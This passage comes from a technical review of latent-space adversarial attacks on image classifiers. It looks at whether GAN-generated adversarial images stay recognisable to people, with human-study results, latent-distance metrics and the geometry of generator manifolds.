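
People see the source class when $x_2$ is below 1.9 and the target class when it is above 1.9. The classifier outputs the target class when $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 3. The search starts at z⁰ = (0.5, 0.2), which gives the image (0.5, 0.6). People see the source class in this image because $x_2$ is 0.6, and the classifier outputs the source class because the sum is 1.1.

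Raising $z_2$ increases the sum three times as fast as raising $z_1$, so steepest ascent moves $z_2$ three times as far, along the path (0.5 + t, 0.2 + 3t). The sum along this path is 1.1 + 10t, which reaches 3 at t = 0.19, where the image is (0.69, 2.31). The second pixel is well above 1.9, so people now see the target class too. The search has produced a label flip, and the classifier's new answer just beyond this point is correct.

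If a hard ball limits each latent number to moving by at most r, the largest possible sum is 1.1 + 4r. With r = 0.4, that is 2.7, so the ball contains no successes. With r = 0.5, it is 3.1, and the ball does contain successes. But $x_1$ can be at most 1.0 in this ball, so a success needs $x_2$ above 2.0, which makes every success a label flip.

Some images fool only the classifier. One lies just past z = (2.4, 0.2), outside both balls, where the second pixel is still 0.6 and people would have no doubt about the class. The nearest such images are only inside the ball if r is slightly more than 0.6. A ball with r = 0.7 contains some of them, such as z = (1.15, 0.62), which gives the image (1.15, 1.86). Steepest ascent still doesn't find them, because its path to the label flip also fits inside that ball.

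| Largest move allowed per latent number | What fools the classifier inside the ball |
|---|---|
| up to 0.475 | nothing |
| above 0.475 and up to 0.6 | label flips only |
| above 0.6 | label flips and valid adversarial images |

The ball with r = 0.4 protects the label in one sense, since $x_2$ cannot rise above 1.8 inside it. But Algorithm 1 discards failed searches and draws a new starting point. Suppose the next one is (0.5, 0.35), which both people and the classifier also assign to the source class. The ball of radius 0.4 around this point contains successes, but all of them have $x_2$ above 2.1. From (1.5, 0.2), by contrast, steepest ascent reaches (1.59, 1.41), which is a valid adversarial image. Shrinking the ball changes which starting points lead to a success, but does not guarantee that the success is recognisable.

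The problem comes from measuring distance in latent space. A steepest-ascent attack on the pixels would raise both equally and reach (1.45, 1.55), where people still see the source class. That image is closer to the original in pixel space than the label flip is, but farther in latent space. The generator stretches the second latent direction by a factor of three, so a small move in latent space can make a change that people notice.

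The result also depends on which direction is stretched. If the generator produced (3$z_1$, $z_2$) instead, a search from the same initial image would end at (2.21, 0.79), a valid adversarial image. A small latent ball preserves the label only if the features that define the class change slowly with z, and the penalty does not ensure that they do.

Poursaeed and colleagues' attack shows this mismatch in practice. On LSUN, a collection of scene and object photographs, they used a step size of 0.2 for StyleGAN's noise variables and 0.004 for its style variables. The noise changes were barely visible, while the style changes, made with steps fifty times smaller, altered colours and poses and even added or removed objects. The two kinds of variable have different natural scales, so the ratio itself means little, but a single numerical limit for both would restrict these changes very unevenly.

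### Measuring latent distance by the likelihood of noise

Song and colleagues give no reason for measuring each latent entry separately. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2021), in *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models*, used ordinary straight-line distance, the l₂ norm, and justified it with a model of natural noise. Take a latent vector z, add a standard normal vector n multiplied by a noise level σ, and shrink the result:

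$$z' = \frac{z + \sigma n}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2}}.$$

Adding noise increases the variance of each entry from 1 to 1 + σ², and dividing the vector by √(1 + σ²) restores it to 1. A noisy version of a random latent vector therefore has the same distribution as a fresh draw from the prior. When σ is close to zero, the noise hardly changes the vector, and when σ is very large, the noise replaces it with an unrelated one.

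Let Δ be the difference between z′ and the shrunken original, $z/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$. The logarithm of Δ's probability density is a constant minus

$$\frac{1 + \sigma^2}{2\sigma^2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2^2.$$

The density depends only on the length of Δ, so limiting the length excludes exactly the least likely noise. A per-coordinate limit does not do this. If each of 128 entries can move by at most 0.1, moving one entry to its limit gives a length of 0.1, and moving all of them gives 1.13. With σ = 0.5, the first change is about 24 times as likely as the second, though both just reach the limit.

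This reasoning justifies the choice of distance, but it does not make an attack's result typical of natural noise, because the attacker chooses the direction of Δ to fool the classifier, while random noise has no preferred direction. Buzhinsky and colleagues found that searching for misclassifications with random noise is very inefficient.

Their attack was a version of PGD in latent space that kept the search strictly inside an l₂ ball around the shrunken vector. It was untargeted and stopped as soon as the class changed. To estimate the smallest change that worked, they began with a large ball and restarted the search with the radius reduced to the length of the smallest successful change so far. They divided all lengths by the square root of the number of latent entries, so a random latent vector has a length of about 1, and a corner of Song and colleagues' ball is at a distance from its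 centre equal to the tolerance ε.

The main experiments covered MNIST digits, CelebA faces labelled female or male, and LSUN pictures of bedrooms and church exteriors. Buzhinsky and colleagues trained a separate generative model for each class. For each dataset they also trained fifteen classifiers, three in each of five groups: briefly trained, fully trained, trained on ordinary variations such as small rotations and colour changes, trained on images with visible random noise, and trained on both. The noise training made the classifiers more resistant to pixel attacks. The search ran on 600 images per classifier, some generated from random latent vectors and others reconstructed from real images. The table gives the range of the five group averages with σ = 0.5.

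| | MNIST | CelebA | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent entries | 64 | 511 | 511 |
| Smallest change found, generated images | 0.297–0.341 | 0.050–0.067 | 0.041–0.063 |
| Smallest change found, reconstructed images | 0.302–0.347 | 0.070–0.095 | 0.065–0.103 |
| Radius of fixed ball | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Generated images still classified correctly after a search of that ball | 37.9–45.4% | 7.6–17.1% | 7.3–26.2% |

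For faces, a ball of radius 0.1 contained a misclassified image in more than four out of five cases. The random noise that motivated the measure has a typical length of 0.45 at σ = 0.5, roughly seven to nine times the average smallest change needed to cause misclassification of a generated face. Generated images needed smaller changes than reconstructed ones. Buzhinsky and colleagues attributed this to the lower quality of generated images, which makes a classifier less confident before any change is made.

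These lengths suggest that Song and colleagues' latent balls were often too small to contain a successful vector. On MNIST, the average smallest change was about three times their tolerance of 0.1. On CelebA, it was at least fifty times the tolerance of 0.001 for turning "female" into "male". The comparison is rough because the two groups used different generators and classifiers, and Buzhinsky and colleagues measured from the shrunken vector. Even so, many of Song and colleagues' searches probably either left the ball, as the soft penalty allows, or failed and restarted elsewhere. They did not report how far their successful vectors had moved.

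Small latent changes did not reliably produce clean images. On CelebA, about half of the smallest changes found with σ = 0.5 produced visible artefacts, although Buzhinsky and colleagues describe the altered faces and scenes as perceptually close to the originals. These artefacts appeared even though the altered latent vectors were more likely under the prior than the originals. Image quality improved at σ = 1, where the search starts from a vector shrunk by 29% instead of 11%, which moves the image closer to an average member of its class. The average smallest change for generated faces was almost the same at both settings (0.049–0.066 at σ = 1), so the position of the ball's centre affected quality separately from the size of the change. On MNIST, the changes were large and moved the latent vectors into regions where the generators had not been trained.

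The classifiers trained on noise provide further evidence that latent distance is a poor guide to visible change. On CelebA, noise training quadrupled the average smallest pixel change that fooled a fully trained classifier, from 0.0028 to 0.0118 in l₂ length, scaled for the number of pixels. The average smallest latent change for reconstructed faces fell slightly, from 0.095 to 0.088, but the resulting images were, on average, farther from the originals in pixels. Latent moves of similar length therefore changed the picture by different amounts, depending on the classifier being attacked.

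A smaller test on ImageNet used five existing classifiers and BigGAN, a generator that can produce images of any specified class among ImageNet's 1,000. One classifier had been trained to resist pixel attacks. The smallest pixel change that fooled it was about 14 times as large as for the next best classifier, but the smallest latent change was only 5% larger.

In their abstract, Buzhinsky and colleagues link latent robustness to a classifier's ordinary accuracy "rather than its conventional adversarial robustness", but in their results section they call the evidence on adversarial robustness inconclusive. Resistance to pixel attacks had a small positive correlation with the average smallest latent change needed to cause a misclassification, but a negative one with the share of images that withstood a search within a fixed ball around the starting point. The researchers suspected that the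 two search strategies might explain the difference. Because PGD may miss the nearest misclassified image, all the measured distances are likely to be somewhat too large.

Buzhinsky and colleagues counted any change in the classifier's answer as a success, and no person labelled the altered images. They acknowledged that some of the changed answers might therefore be correct, and suggested having people label the images, as Song and colleagues had done.

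## How often do people still recognise the images?

Song and colleagues showed images that had fooled the classifier to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers recognised the source class in 84% to 92% of the images overall, depending on the experiment. The researchers had chosen the datasets partly because people find them easy to label. Later studies, which used other latent searches and some harder datasets, mostly found much lower rates.

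### How the workers voted

Each worker saw ten images at a time, each with a button for every possible label and an "N/A" button for pictures that did not look legitimate or belonged to no class. Choosing from the whole list is a stricter test than answering "Is this a 5?", which invites people to agree. Five workers labelled each image, and the majority label became its true label. When workers labelled real MNIST digits in the same way, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the dataset's labels, so careless voting can explain very few of the failures.

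A majority vote hides how much the workers disagreed. An image that three workers call a 5 and two call "N/A" counts the same as one that all five call a 5. All five workers agreed on only about half of the adversarial images, from a little over 40% to about 55% depending on the dataset.

Some of that disagreement is probably carelessness. If workers make mistakes independently, a five-worker majority that is right 99.6% of the time implies that each worker errs about 8% of the time. All five would then agree on about two-thirds of real digits. Song and colleagues did not report how often all five agreed on real digits, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement came from the images.

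### Digits, house numbers and faces

Song and colleagues made 10,000 images, 1,000 of each digit, for the untargeted attack on each of the two certified MNIST classifiers. The table gives the percentage of images in which the majority saw the source class.

| Source class | Attack on Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang | Attack on Kolter and Wong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| 1 | 48.3% | 57.3% |
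| 2 | 86.7% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 93.7% | 94.0% |
| 4 | 94.7% | 93.7% |
| 5 | 85.7% | 89.6% |
| 6 | 93.4% | 95.7% |
| 7 | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| 8 | 96.8% | 96.3% |
| 9 | 95.0% | 93.5% |
| All digits | 86.6% | 88.8% |

Workers recognised only about half of the 1s, compared with 90.8% and 92.3% of the other nine digits taken together. The 7s had the next lowest rate. These two digits make up a fifth of the images but more than half of the failures. They had the lowest rates with both classifiers, which suggests the cause lies in the generator or in the shapes of the digits. The paper offers no explanation, but a 1 is a single stroke, so a search may not be able to alter much without losing the digit.

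The targeted attacks had 100 images for each pair of source and target classes. The ten digits form 90 pairs, for a total of 9,000 images. The two face classes, female and male, form two pairs, for a total of 200 images.

| Data | Images per version | Source class recognised, no pixel noise | Source class recognised, with pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9,000 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 9,000 | 84.2% | 91.6% |
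| CelebA | 200 | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The CelebA figures are the least informative. With 200 images, a difference of 4.4 points between the two versions could easily be chance. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of images out of 200, so the actual totals must have differed slightly from 200. A worker who couldn't tell the sex of a face would also be right half the time by guessing, compared with one time in ten for digits.

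The 7.4-point gain on SVHN is too large to be due to chance, but the pixel noise may not have caused it. The noisy version also took 300 steps instead of 200, with a step size five times as large.

Song and colleagues did not report how many failures were label flips and how many were votes for "N/A". Even if every failure had been an unrecognisable image, such images would have made up at most 15.8% of the total in any of these experiments, so they were not common overall on digits, house numbers and faces. They may have been common among the 1s, where the same reasoning gives upper limits of 51.7% for one classifier and 42.7% for the other.

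The paper also gives no baseline recognition rate for images generated without any search, so it is unclear whether the search caused most of the failures. If workers would have rejected a tenth of these baseline images as well, most of the failures would be the generator's ordinary mistakes rather than effects of the search.

The choice of data probably helped people recognise the images. Song and colleagues wrote that digits and gender are easier and less ambiguous for workers to judge than Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles). In a published review, a NIPS 2018 referee objected that the datasets were small and simple, and that it was unknown whether the attack would work on ImageNet.

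### Recognisable images that look fake

An image can be easy to recognise and still look wrong. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, give the example of a digitally altered picture of a dog. People might recognise the dog at once without believing that the picture is real.

Song and colleagues tested realism separately on MNIST. To see whether a pixel attack with a generous limit would do as well as theirs, they raised the limit on PGD until its success rate against each certified classifier was similar to that of their own attack. This took a limit of 0.31 for one classifier and 0.2 for the other. Workers then saw pairs of images, one adversarial and one a random digit from the dataset, and had to pick the adversarial one. If they could see no difference, they would be right half the time.

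| Attacked classifier | Latent attack picked out | PGD picked out |
|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang | 76.8% | 92.9% |
| Kolter and Wong | 78.2% | 87.6% |

The latent attack was harder to spot than PGD, but not very hard. If workers guessed whenever they noticed nothing, rates of 76.8% and 78.2% mean that they noticed something wrong with about 54% and 56% of the images, respectively. The corresponding figures for PGD are 86% and 75%.

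The NIPS reviewer who had called the paper's machine learning "fairly standard" was not convinced by this test. The reviewer wrote that the latent attack's samples also looked tampered with, "or at least clearly distorted", while the PGD images looked like ordinary MNIST digits on a fuzzy background. Real MNIST digits have a plain background, so the fuzz gives the image away immediately without making the digit harder to read. The objection seems right. The test shows that workers can spot a speckled background, but using photographs with varied backgrounds, as the reviewer suggested, would have revealed more about the digits themselves.

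In a larger study of realism, *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) asked 346 people to rate 100 images each from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Half the images were real ImageNet photographs, and half had been altered by one of six unrestricted attacks. Three of the attacks recolour a photograph, and three alter it with a diffusion model. Average ratings ranged from −1.69 to −0.52 for the altered images and from 0.59 to 1.03 for the real ones. The researchers would have treated a gap of up to 0.2 as too small to matter, but the gap was much larger for every attack.

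The attacked classifier had been trained against pixel attacks, which may have forced the attacks to make more visible changes. The study also left out attacks that generate images from scratch. It did not have people identify what the images showed, so it gives no recognition rate to compare with those for the latent attack. Its results still make it hard to believe claims that people cannot notice unrestricted attacks.

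Fazlija and colleagues also complain that earlier human studies, including the one by Song and colleagues, give no statistically significant evidence about realism. This is a fair criticism of the test with pairs, for which Song and colleagues don't report the number of images or workers. It matters less for the labels, because with 10,000 images per certified classifier, chance would rarely shift the overall rate by more than a percentage point.

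### When people see the wrong class

Riccio and Tonella counted label flips and unrecognisable images separately. They compared five programs that software testers use to generate misclassified images, and recruited 220 assessors on Mechanical Turk. Two assessors looked at each image and could choose one of the ten digits or answer that the image was not a digit. An image was valid if both assessors chose a digit, and invalid if both rejected it. If one accepted it and the other did not, the researchers left it out.

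Two of the programs use a generator to search for images. Sinvad makes random changes to single entries of a latent vector, without using gradients, and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error. For the digits, its generator is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress images into short codes and rebuild them. For ImageNet, Riccio and Tonella replaced the VAE with BigGAN. Feature Perturbations uses a GAN throughout and changes the values inside its first few layers.

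| Program and data | Images | Both assessors agreed on validity | Valid, of those agreed | Showed the source class, of those valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinvad, MNIST | 100 | 96 | 100% | 58% |
| Sinvad, SVHN | 100 | 74 | 90% | 9% |
| Sinvad, ImageNet | 20 | 10 | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations, MNIST | 100 | 94 | 99% | 54% |
| Feature Perturbations, SVHN | 100 | 75 | 81% | 46% |
| Feature Perturbations, ImageNet | 20 | 20 | 100% | 100% |

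Nearly all of Sinvad's house-number images were recognisable, but only 6 of the 67 valid ones still showed the source class. The classifier may have been right about many of the other 61. On ImageNet, the main problem was unrecognisable images. Assessors agreed that 4 of 10 images showed no recognisable class, while only 1 of the 6 valid images had changed class.

The SVHN result needs some caution because people find these pictures hard to read. They are small and blurry, and some include part of a neighbouring digit. A third program, DLFuzz, only adds slight noise to the pixels of real photographs, which should leave the digit unchanged. But assessors saw the expected digit in only half of its valid SVHN images, compared with 99% on MNIST. Some of Sinvad's apparent label flips could be similar misreadings, but misreading is unlikely to explain most of them, because Sinvad's 9% is far below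 DLFuzz's 50%.

The ImageNet result is weaker still, because it comes from 20 images and the two assessors agreed on only half of them. A result of 6 out of 10 is consistent with a true share of valid images anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The menu may also have helped people find the right answer, since it named only two classes (the source class and the classifier's prediction) alongside "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects".

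All the images in the study also came from a single source class per dataset, the digit 5 for both digit datasets and pizza for ImageNet. Song and colleagues found rates from 48.3% to 96.8% for different digits against the same classifier, so results from one class can be misleading.

Both programs in the two ImageNet rows used BigGAN. All 20 images from Feature Perturbations were recognisable pizzas, but assessors confirmed only 5 of Sinvad's 20. Riccio and Tonella suspect the difference arose because Feature Perturbations keeps the values inside the generator within the range seen during training and Sinvad does not. The programs also change different parts of the generator, so the comparison does not isolate that cause.

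### What automatic checks miss

Paying people to look at every image is slow and expensive. Riccio and Tonella therefore tested two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, against the human answers. Each trains a VAE on the classifier's training data and uses it to rebuild the image under test. If the copy is poor, the validator rejects the image as unlike the training data.

Overall, the validators agreed with people 78% of the time. On ImageNet they accepted all 80 images from the four programs tested there, including six that both assessors had rejected (four from Sinvad and two from a pixel attack). ImageNet is so varied that a VAE trained on it learns to copy almost any texture or edge, so it can also copy a meaningless mixture of them. DAIV made the opposite error on MNIST, where it rejected 59 digits from DLFuzz that people could read, because faint background noise made them unlike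 the training images.

The validators also cannot detect a label flip. They accepted all 67 valid house numbers from Sinvad, although 61 no longer showed a 5. A clear picture of a 1 is a normal house number, so a test of whether an image resembles the training data should accept it.

A general-purpose AI model was also an imperfect judge of realism. Fazlija and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the altered photographs on the same scale as their participants. It gave negative ratings to about 89% or more of the images from four of the attacks, but to only 29% from the attack that people also found hardest to spot. Standard image-quality metrics did worse, ranking the six attacks in almost the reverse of the human order.

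### Different datasets, generators and limits

The most useful comparison of generators is *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, by Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024). They ran the same search on GANs, VAEs and the diffusion model Stable Diffusion, and had 364 people label the results, again with two assessors per image. The search is a genetic algorithm that keeps 25 latent vectors at a time, combines and randomly alters those that come closest to fooling the classifier, and stops at the first image that fools it. It keeps every latent number within the range seen during the generator's training.

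For each task, the researchers drew 100 starting points per generator and dropped those that the classifier already got wrong. The table shows the results for the GAN images when the search began with the larger of two step sizes. The last column combines images that both assessors rejected with images they disagreed on, so it overstates the number of unrecognisable images.

| Task | Images that fooled the classifier | Recognised as the source class | Recognised, but not as the source class | Rejected or disputed |
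|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96 | 42 (44%) | 25 (26%) | 29 (30%) |
| SVHN | 83 | 15 (18%) | 15 (18%) | 53 (64%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 69 | 5 (7%) | 17 (25%) | 47 (68%) |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 85 | 23 (27%) | 48 (56%) | 14 (16%) |
| ImageNet, pizza | 99 | 44 (44%) | 42 (42%) | 13 (13%) |

On CIFAR-10, 47 of the 64 failures were images that assessors rejected or could not agree showed anything. Only 14 of the 62 teddy-bear failures were of this kind. The teddy bears failed mainly because people recognised them as something else, so a filter that removed every rejected or disputed image would have missed most of these failures. Label flips and unrecognisable images are therefore separate problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the other.

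These rates are far below those of Song and colleagues, even on MNIST, where the figures are 44% and about 85%. The scoring explains some of the gap, since one dissenting assessor out of two was enough to disqualify an image here, whereas the majority rule allowed two out of five. The GANs, the classifiers and the searches also differed. The genetic algorithm stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes, which may favour pictures that lie between two classes. The studies can't show which difference mattered most.

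Using Stable Diffusion, a newer kind of generator, instead of the GAN made the source class easier to recognise on some tasks and harder on others. Assessors recognised it in 63 of 73 pizza images and 37 of 87 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 5 of 69 CIFAR-10 images from the GAN. They recognised it in only 12 of 87 MNIST images and 4 of 95 SVHN images, both worse than with the GAN. Maryam and colleagues suggest that such small, simple images do not give a diffusion model enough detail to work with. The model had also been trained on large colour images before they adapted it to digits.

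There is little evidence that starting with smaller steps in latent space keeps the images recognisable. When the search began with steps a tenth as large, assessors recognised the source class in 41% of the GAN's pizzas and 27% of its teddy bears, almost the same as before. On SVHN the rate fell slightly, from 18% to 14%. On MNIST, the smaller step fooled the classifier only 8 times, too few to compare. The smaller first step may have made little difference because the algorithm doubles its step whenever it stops making progress, so the first step does not limit how far the search eventually goes.

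In studies with StyleGAN, people also recognise some class in an image more often than they recognise the correct one. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) searched for images on the border between two classes, and raters could identify some class in 71% of the ImageNet pictures but the source class in only 19%.

The wording of the question can matter too. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) gave two assessors misclassified images from a StyleGAN2 search and asked whether each was a valid example of its source class. Without extra constraints on the search, the assessors accepted 23 of 25 clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, but only 13 of 25 CIFAR-10 images and 11 of 25 MNIST digits. Song and colleagues had avoided clothing images as too ambiguous. Ambiguity may raise the score when the question is yes or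 no, because a garment that could be a shirt or a coat is acceptable as a shirt, whereas a worker choosing from the full list of labels might well have picked "coat".

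## Why can a GAN produce images that are off the manifold?

If a latent search finds an unrecognisable image, the generator could already produce it before the attack. Some of these images come from latent vectors that training never covered, but others come from ordinary ones.

### The shell of typical latent vectors

GAN training uses latent vectors from the prior, so nothing corrects the images that very different vectors would produce. Under a standard normal prior, each entry tends to be near zero, which suggests that typical vectors lie near the origin. With many entries, they don't. The squared length of a vector with d entries is

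$$\lVert z \rVert^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_d^2.$$

Each squared coordinate has mean 1 and variance 2, so their sum, the squared length, has mean d and variance 2d. For d = 128, the squared length has mean 128 and standard deviation 16, and the length has mean about 11.3 and standard deviation about 0.7. About 95% of draws have lengths between 9.9 and 12.7. The prior's density is highest at the origin, but there is so little volume nearby that fewer than one draw in two million is shorter than 8. Typical vectors therefore lie in a thin shell of radius about √d.

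Plumerault, Le Borgne and Hudelot (2020), in *Controlling Generative Models with Continuous Factors of Variations*, ran into trouble outside this shell when they searched for latent vectors that would reproduce given images. Their generator was BigGAN, with 128 latent numbers. Plain gradient descent ended at vectors that were unlikely under the prior, and the resulting images looked unrealistic. They therefore required ‖z‖ to be at most √d, which removed the artefacts in their published example. That example is their only evidence for the limit, because their larger test, on 1,000 photographs, compared ways of measuring image differences. (They also write that the variance of the length shrinks to zero as d grows. It actually approaches ½, so the shell never becomes infinitely thin.)

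Limiting a latent vector's length to √d still allows vectors from the nearly empty region inside the shell. Leśniak, Sieradzki and Podolak (2018), in *On Latent Distributions Without Finite Mean in Generative Models*, compared images from vectors inside and outside the shell. They trained a GAN on small CelebA faces, usually with 100 latent numbers. Vectors much longer than those in training gave unrealistic images. Vectors near the origin often gave sensible but less varied faces, and with 200 latent numbers the faces were noisy. They had little success reproducing the faulty images that an earlier study had reported near the origin, and suspected that such faults came from weak networks or from stopping training too early. They judged all these images by eye.

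They suggested that long vectors do more harm because they produce larger values inside the network. Every layer of their generator except the last used ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so doubling the latent vector roughly doubles these values. The last layer squeezes them into the allowed brightness range, so very large ones push pixels to the extremes and give harsh, saturated colours. Short vectors avoid this, which may also explain why Buzhinsky and colleagues got cleaner images when they shrank their starting vectors more.

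### Does the attack leave the shell?

On MNIST, Song and colleagues' tolerance was 0.1 for each of 128 entries. A search that stays within this limit lengthens z most if it moves every entry away from zero by 0.1. The entries of a typical vector have an average size of about 0.8, so the new length is about

$$\sqrt{128 + 2 \times 0.1 \times (128 \times 0.8) + 128 \times 0.1^2} \approx 12.2.$$

The vector's length has grown by 0.9, or 1.3 standard deviations, and about one in eleven random draws is longer. If the search instead moved each entry by 0.1 in directions unrelated to the vector, the length would grow by only about 0.06. With the SVHN tolerance of 0.01, the length grows by at most 0.09. Leaving the shell therefore cannot be the main cause of failures inside balls this small.

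The hinge penalty lets a search exceed the tolerance, but the search would have to exceed it by a lot to make a typical vector three standard deviations longer than average. It would have to move every entry away from zero by about 0.22, or by about 0.64 if the direction of each move were unrelated to the entry's sign. Some of the MNIST searches may have gone this far.

The shell matters more when the limit is large or absent. Maryam and colleagues kept each latent entry within the range seen in training, but the vector as a whole can still leave the shell. An entry of 2 is not unusual under a normal prior, but a vector of 128 such entries has a length of 22.6, twice the typical value.

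A vector in the shell can also give a bad image. In *Diamond in the rough*, Wen, Benitez-Quiroz and colleagues (2021) took random vectors for PGAN, a GAN that produces faces, and moved them around the shell without changing their length. Some of the starting images were so malformed that they were hard to identify as faces, and moving their vectors made the faces recognisable. The vectors had typical lengths throughout, so length cannot explain the difference.

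### Bridges between separate kinds of image

*Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh, 2018) argued that real images may lie on several separate pieces instead of one connected manifold, so a picture of a bird often cannot change gradually into a picture of a cat without passing through pictures that show neither. Latent space under a normal prior has no such gaps, so a continuous path joins any two latent vectors. The generator is also continuous, so it turns that path into an unbroken sequence of images. If the sequence starts with a bird and ends with a cat, and the two lie on separate pieces, the images that bridge the gap must be off the manifold.

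Their simplest example has one latent number, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and only two real data values, −2 and 2. A perfect generator would jump from one value to the other, but a neural network's output changes continuously, so it has to pass through the values in between. If its slope is at most L, going from −2 to 2 takes up at least 4/L of the latent interval, which has length 2, so at least a fraction 2/L of random draws land between the real values. With L = 40, that is 5%. A steeper generator can lower this fraction but can't reduce it to zero. A generator can avoid the gap only by never producing one of the two values.

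Khayatkhoei and colleagues also trained GANs on a mixture of 20,000 faces and 20,000 bedrooms. A single-generator Wasserstein GAN produced some pictures that combined a face with a bedroom. They then replaced the generator with five smaller ones and let training determine how often to use each. Their published samples from this version contained no such hybrids. This supports their explanation, because separate generators do not have to connect faces to bedrooms.

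Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, proved a limit for normal priors. Suppose the real images form two equally common pieces separated by a distance D, and the generator never stretches a latent distance by more than a factor L. Suppose also that it draws from both pieces equally often. Its precision α, the share of its images that lie on the real pieces, must then satisfy

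$$\alpha + \frac{D}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,L}\, \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(\alpha/2)\right]^2\right) \le 1,$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x. If D/L is 0.25, precision cannot exceed about 90%. The proof uses the fact that, among regions with a given probability under a normal distribution, one with a flat boundary has the least probability near its edge. The best possible generator therefore divides latent space with a flat slab, which holds the bridge, and puts one kind of image on each side. More pieces need more boundaries. For fixed D and L, the highest possible precision falls to zero as the number of pieces grows, if the generator keeps covering the same share of them.

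They also measured precision for Wasserstein GANs trained on two datasets. They counted a generated image as on the manifold if, in a classifier's internal features, it was about as close to some real image as that real image was to its own neighbours. Precision was 91.2% on MNIST digits and 86.3% on Fashion-MNIST clothing, so by this measure about 9% of randomly generated digits and 14% of clothing images were off the manifold without any attack. Song and colleagues' failure rates on MNIST were 11% to 15%, not much higher than 9%, so the generator's ordinary mistakes could account for a large part of them. The comparison is rough because Song and colleagues had people judge the images and used a generator that also received a class label.

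A generator that crosses gaps steeply should have a large Jacobian on the bridges. Tanielian and colleagues ranked images by the overall size of the Jacobian, and the highest-ranked ones included digits that resembled both a 0 and a 6, and shoes with unrealistic shapes. Discarding the top fifth raised precision to 93.3% on MNIST and 89.8% on Fashion-MNIST, which implies that this fifth contained about two-fifths of the off-manifold images, twice as many as a random fifth would. The remaining off-manifold images came from less steep parts of latent space, so steepness only partly predicts which images are off the manifold.

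The theory applies less directly to a generator that takes a class label as input. The label is discrete, so the generator can treat each class separately and does not need to connect 5s to 3s. Tanielian and colleagues accept that this reduces the problem, but argue that a varied class, such as ImageNet's "bubble", can itself consist of separate pieces. It is less clear that handwritten 5s do. Khayatkhoei and colleagues assumed that their datasets were disconnected and left checking this to future work. They also noted that some 4s and 9s may blend into each other. *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020) describes labelled datasets as often disconnected, but gives video as an exception, because consecutive frames barely differ even when the labelled action changes. If all recognisable 5s form one connected piece, the theorem gives no reason to expect the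 generator to produce bad ones.

Sparse training data can lead a model to produce off-manifold images even when the manifold is connected. In a toy experiment in *MaDeL* (2026), the real data lay on a circle, but the training set contained only scattered points from it. Models trained with standard measures of error filled the gaps along straight lines, which passed inside the circle. A measure that separated movement along the circle from movement away from it reduced the share of outputs that were off the manifold to nearly zero. This measure relied on the circle's true shape. The true shape of the manifold is unknown for photographs, so a model has to learn an approximation.

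### Equal latent steps, unequal changes to the image

A small latent step v changes the image by about Jv, where J is the generator's Jacobian. The singular values of J measure how much J stretches steps along a set of perpendicular latent directions. For the earlier made-up generator, which maps ($z_1$, $z_2$) to ($z_1$, 3$z_2$), the singular values are 3 and 1.

The most stretched direction need not follow a single latent number. Suppose another generator computes its two pixels as

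$$x_1 = 5z_1 + 4z_2, \qquad x_2 = 4z_1 + 5z_2.$$

Raising both latent numbers by 0.1 brightens both pixels by 0.9, almost the whole range from black to white. Raising $z_1$ by 0.1 and lowering $z_2$ by 0.1 brightens one pixel by 0.1 and darkens the other by 0.1. Both moves reach the edge of a latent ball with a tolerance of 0.1, but the first changes the image nine times as much because the singular values are 9 and 1. Testing the latent numbers one at a time would not reveal this difference, because each has an equally large effect on its own.

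Real generators are far more uneven. In *Is Generator Conditioning Causally Related to GAN Performance?*, Odena, Buckman and colleagues (2018) measured the ratio of the largest squared singular value to the smallest in GANs trained on MNIST. The ratio rose quickly early in training, and its logarithm ranged from about 12 to 20 depending on the latent vector. The paper does not give the logarithm's base, but if it is natural, the most stretched direction changed the image about 400 to 22,000 times as much as the least stretched one. Across ten training runs, the most uneven generators often omitted some digit entirely from a sample of 360 images.

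Keeping the ratio low during training improved the average quality of the GANs, but not the quality of the best ones. A low ratio also does not guarantee good images. Odena and colleagues trained a generator without a discriminator to memorise particular images. Its ratio was low, but random latent vectors often produced indistinct digits.

Wang and Ponce examined larger generators, including BigGAN and StyleGAN2, in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications* (2021). They used a measure of image difference designed to match human perception. The squared singular values spanned five to ten orders of magnitude. For a given class, 29 of the 128 directions in BigGAN's latent space accounted for 99% of the sum of the squared singular values. In one StyleGAN2 face generator, 7 of 512 directions did.

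They also showed the changes to 185 people. Along the ten most stretched directions, 93.5% of participants reported seeing a change, compared with 48.5% along the ten least stretched, even though the steps along the most stretched directions were 5 to 10 times smaller. In face generators, the most stretched directions included turning the head and changing the person's age or sex.

This could matter for attacks that try to change a classifier's answer from female to male or the reverse. If sex is one of the most stretched directions, even a small latent ball may contain clear faces of both sexes, so the search could return a label flip, meaning a face that is actually of the other sex. Song and colleagues used a different face generator, whose most stretched directions may differ.

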